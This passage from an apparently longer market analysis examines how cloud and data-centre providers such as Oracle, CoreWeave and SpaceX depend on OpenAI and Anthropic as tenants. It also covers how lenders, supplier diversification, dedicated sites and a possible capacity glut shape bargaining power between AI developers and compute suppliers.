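Oracle rejects the doubts about its funding. On 20 November, after raising $20 billion that month, it said it had "secured all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026). It raised the money by selling shares and bonds, and it also has financing from its suppliers (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). The statement answers whether Oracle can pay for construction,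 but it doesn't show that OpenAI can pay the rent for five years.

CoreWeave, a much smaller company, also depends on OpenAI. By September 2025 OpenAI had agreed to pay it up to $22.4 billion, about 40 per cent of the $55.6 billion CoreWeave's customers had committed by then. CoreWeave has since added Anthropic as a customer, in a deal reported at $6.8 billion, so OpenAI's share may have fallen. It used to depend on Microsoft, which supplied 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024.

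| Provider | Anchor customer | What the share measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Anthropic, according to Bloomberg | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 34.5% |
| SpaceX's AI division | Anthropic, according to Bloomberg | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About 67% |
| Oracle | OpenAI | Committed future revenue, November 2026 | About 45% |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | Committed future revenue, September 2025 | About 40% |
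| CoreWeave | Microsoft | Revenue, 2024 | 62% |

The main risk for Oracle and CoreWeave is that OpenAI can't pay, while the risk for SpaceX is that Anthropic chooses to leave. OpenAI can't simply leave its contract with Oracle, but if it ran short of money, Oracle might accept a lower rent rather than face years in court and empty data centers.

### How lenders limit a provider's choices

Builders borrow on the strength of a tenant's promise to pay, so a developer has a good deal of influence before it signs anything. Once the loan is in place, the lender's conditions restrict what the provider can agree to. Lenders often set a minimum for

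debt coverage = (rent − running costs) ÷ debt payments

Suppose a site earns $100 million a month, costs $10 million to run and has debt payments of $70 million. Its coverage is 1.29. If the loan requires at least 1.2, a 10 per cent discount for the tenant would reduce coverage to 1.14 and put the provider in default. The lender could then demand early repayment.

This can help the provider in a negotiation, because "our bank won't allow it" is more believable than an ordinary refusal. But the provider is in a weak position if the tenant really can leave, since the debt payments continue when the rent stops. The tenant is then in effect negotiating with the lender, which would rather have $90 million a month than nothing. A provider with this kind of loan is likely to refuse small favours but give way to a serious threat to leave.

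Such loans also discourage a provider from threatening its tenant. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion in July 2025 to buy equipment for an OpenAI contract. It could hardly cancel that contract to seek a higher rent, because the lenders expect to be repaid from OpenAI's payments. Cape Fear Advisors note that SpaceX has more freedom because it borrows on its own credit. In October the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported Musk as saying that SpaceX had completed $40 billion of debt financing for GPUs. Most of it was bonds that SpaceX can repay early.

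### Several suppliers and several types of chip

A developer can strengthen its fallback by dividing its work among suppliers. If they are all the same size and work can move freely between them, the amount of extra capacity it needs to survive the loss of one is

spare capacity needed = 1 ÷ (number of suppliers − 1)

To withstand the loss of any one supplier, a developer that splits its computing capacity equally between two suppliers needs 100 per cent more than it uses. With five suppliers it needs 25 per cent more, and with ten it needs 11 per cent more. Chips that normally do research can serve as the spare capacity, so a developer like Anthropic may not have to leave any idle.

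A developer can move work freely between suppliers only if its software runs on all of their chips. Engineers have to adapt the code to each type of chip and then check that the answers match, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers. Scheduling software can then send each job to the chips that run it most cheaply. Forlini reports that Anthropic's scheduling software covers Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

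Developers pay engineers to support each additional type of chip, and those engineers then have another set of faults to find. In September 2025 Anthropic said that three faults had made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One came from software that translates code for Google's TPUs, so it did not affect the same model on other chips.

OpenAI has been slower to diversify because Microsoft was its only cloud provider until January 2025. It now also rents from Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, and it has ordered up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. In October 2025 it announced another 10 gigawatts of chips that it is designing with Broadcom, for installation between late 2026 and the end of 2029.

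Developers whose code runs on Nvidia GPUs have the widest choice of providers, because almost every provider rents them out. If Anthropic left SpaceX, it could move that work to Lambda or Nscale with few changes, and it might save money. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) puts Anthropic's recent deals with those two companies for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, at about $16 billion per gigawatt a year, compared with about $25 billion for Anthropic's original SpaceX lease. The cheaper chips arrive later, so they help Anthropic more in negotiations over capacity for 2028 than for next month.

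PitchBook estimated in the second quarter that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or roughly two and a half to four months of the original rent. The rent is now about two and a half times as high, so the move would probably cost much more. PitchBook nevertheless raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 after SpaceX disclosed the lease, because a contracted price is easier to predict than a short-term one. But a more predictable price doesn't make Anthropic more independent, since a competitor owns the chips and can end the lease.

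### Dedicated sites

Developers can go further by arranging their own data centres. Anthropic announced its first large project in November 2025, a $50 billion plan with the data centre developer Fluidstack for sites in Texas and New York. Anthropic (2025) said the sites would open during 2026. By June it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease other American data centres, according to Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which relays a report by The Information.

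In August, Anthropic formed Theseus Infrastructure with Macquarie, an Australian asset manager, and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. Macquarie (2026) said that Theseus would design each site for Anthropic and lease it to the company under long-term agreements, starting in the United States. Macquarie's funds and GIC own and finance the sites, as Dina (2026) explains in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. Anthropic has also held early talks about leasing up to a gigawatt of capacity from a company that the investment firm Apollo controls, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*.

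These projects are part of Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to lease buildings and chips separately. The largest chip contract so far is a five-year lease from Broadcom, with rent of about $125.2 billion before interest.

OpenAI's equivalent is Stargate, a four-year, $500 billion plan it announced in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Oracle runs the Abilene campus, where OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model. In November 2026, Oracle said that Abilene was nearly complete and that the next campus, in Shackelford County, would receive its first Vera Rubin systems within weeks. OpenAI has more direct control in Milam County, where it chose SoftBank's energy company to build and operate the site and invested $500 million in that company.

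| Project | Developer | Size or cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack sites, Texas and New York | Anthropic | $50 billion | Opening planned during 2026 |
| TeraWulf campus, Kentucky | Anthropic | About 401 megawatts, on a twenty-year lease | Delivery in 2027 and 2028 |
| Chip lease from Broadcom | Anthropic | About $125.2 billion over five years | Signed in 2026 |
| Theseus Infrastructure | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Announced in August 2026 |
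| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | About 1.2 gigawatts | Nearly complete in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | OpenAI | About a gigawatt | First new systems due around the end of 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | 1.2 gigawatts | Builder chosen in January 2026 |

A dedicated site should be cheaper than a cloud contract. 22V Research puts the rent for a building with power but no chips at about $2 billion per gigawatt a year. Parekh estimates that a complete gigawatt costs at least $50 billion to build. Subtracting about $12 billion for the building leaves roughly $38 billion for chips and networks, or $7.6 billion a year over five years. With rent and about half a billion dollars for electricity, the total is around $10 billion a year before interest and staff, well below the $16 billion that Lambda and Nscale charge. Some of the difference is the neoclouds' profit, and some pays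 them for raising the money and taking the risk.

Neither developer can afford to own everything it plans to use. OpenAI told investors in April that it would have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Building that much would cost at least $1.5 trillion at Parekh's price, but OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. Landlords and lenders would therefore have to pay for much of the construction and recover their money later.

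### How much independence the new sites bring

Not all of the new sites will be ready before SpaceX can end its agreement with Anthropic. Either company can give notice from January 2027, but nearly all of Anthropic's $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September. AMD's agreement, for example, still depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms. If Anthropic threatened to leave in January, SpaceX would know that much of the replacement capacity did not yet exist.

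Anthropic's firm commitments are more reassuring. Cape Fear Advisors put firm long-term payments to companies such as Google, Amazon and Broadcom at about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. That averages $11.5 billion a quarter, more than twice the $4.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, excluding short-term purchases. If deliveries keep pace with the payments, losing SpaceX would remove about 45 per cent of Anthropic's compute, measured by cost, instead of about two thirds. The loss would still be severe, and it would be worse in the spring than in the autumn because many of the deliveries come later in the year.

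Anthropic's hurry also weakens its position with the builders. Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that Anthropic is pressing its partners to speed up about $530 billion of data-centre leases because each server that comes online sooner could be very profitable. A builder that knows this can charge extra for an earlier date.

Dedicated sites also create new kinds of dependence. A twenty-year lease lasts four times as long as Broadcom's chip lease, so Anthropic will have to keep paying for some buildings long after it has replaced the chips inside them. 22V Research expects Broadcom's chips to make up more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's total by the end of the decade. A delay at Broadcom, or at the factories in Taiwan that make its chips, could therefore affect most of Anthropic's new capacity at once.

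Broadcom, Macquarie and TeraWulf don't sell models that compete with Claude. They might ask for a higher price when a contract ends, but they would gain nothing from weakening Anthropic, and Broadcom would lose one of its largest customers. Google does compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic has discussed asking it for financial support to help secure leases, presumably because landlords trust Google's credit more than Anthropic's. If Google guaranteed the rent, Anthropic would depend on a competitor for the leases meant to reduce how much capacity it rents from competitors.

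### Control of the models

Developers also supply AI models that providers want to use. Dong, relaying an article by The Information, reports that Anthropic cut off xAI's access to Claude in January 2026. Six people told The Information that xAI had spent months training its own coding model on Claude's answers. Some xAI engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts until Anthropic closed those accounts, and xAI also accessed Claude through another company, Blackbox AI, as late as mid-May.

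xAI wanted Claude enough to look for ways around the ban, and it found some, which shows that access is difficult to withhold. But losing access did not put xAI out of business, and neither company has said that Anthropic offered to restore it as part of the May lease.

A developer can do much more harm to a company that sells its models than to a company that only uses them. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. Windsurf had to get Claude through other suppliers or offer its customers other models. SpaceX is now open to similar pressure because it owns Cursor, which grew by selling access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic cut Cursor off, it would lose Cursor's payments, but some of the programmers who use Cursor might switch to Claude Code.

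Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their clouds, and Microsoft also uses it in Copilot. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from one of them, some business customers would probably buy it from another. Threatening to withdraw gives Anthropic only limited leverage, because it would lose sales too and its contracts may not allow it. Anthropic could more easily launch new models on its own service first, unless a contract forbids that. FTC staff found such a clause in at least one partnership.

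### What a glut would do

A glut of capacity would favour developers, but chips remained scarce in autumn 2026, and Google wanted more of them from SpaceX. The fall in AI shares that autumn was not evidence of a glut. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the heaviest selling, on 5 November, partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending.

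Tighter credit could prolong the shortage, because builders that can't borrow don't open new sites. Musk predicted in October that most of the world's "200+ neoclouds" would fail or merge. He competes with them, but the price of insuring Oracle's debt suggests that lenders share some of his concern. Companies that investors liked could still raise money. Oracle raised its $20 billion in November, and Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed.

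A credit squeeze and a fall in demand would have nearly opposite effects on a developer's position:

| | Builders can't borrow, but demand stays strong | Demand for AI falls |
|---|---|---|
| Price of capacity | Rises, because fewer sites open | Falls, because sites stand empty |
| Weaker providers | Cancel sites they haven't finished | Lose tenants and default on loans |
| Developer with long fixed contracts | Pays less than newcomers, if the capacity arrives | Pays more than newcomers |
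| Developer with short leases | Pays more or loses its chips | Gets a discount or leaves |

Anthropic has many suppliers, but about three quarters of its commitments are firm, which limits how much it would benefit from falling prices. Cape Fear Advisors lists $44.4 billion of long-term payments for 2028. If capacity cost half as much by then, Anthropic would pay about $22 billion more that year than a competitor that had waited to buy the same capacity. Anthropic's income is far less certain, because about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. As of June, customers had committed to paying it only about $10.8 billion, according to Kahn.

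A developer in serious trouble could still renegotiate a fixed contract. Suppose demand collapsed and OpenAI, with five years left on its contract, couldn't pay Oracle. If Oracle needed a year to find other tenants, who would pay 40 per cent less, the formula at the start of this section gives a lowest acceptable rent of 48 per cent of the original. Oracle would do better accepting any offer above that than taking the chips back. However, Oracle's lenders would have to agree, and other investors in OpenAI might have lost most of their money by then.

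A provider's data centres may keep running even if the provider fails. Lenders usually want a site with a paying customer to stay open, particularly in a glut, when the customer is paying more than the market price. The developer is at greater risk if the provider fails during a shortage. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company reject a burdensome contract, so new owners could drop a cheap cloud contract and charge more for the same chips. The developer would be left with a claim for damages, probably worth only part of its loss. A company that leases a building has better protection, because it can usually stay until the lease ends even if the landlord rejects the lease. Dedicated sites give Anthropic some protection against this risk that its contracts with Lambda and Nscale may not.

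Cheap capacity might not last. If many neoclouds failed, the strongest companies could buy their sites and would face fewer competitors when demand recovered. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be among the most likely buyers, so Anthropic could end up renting its replacement capacity from the same three companies it is trying to rely on less.
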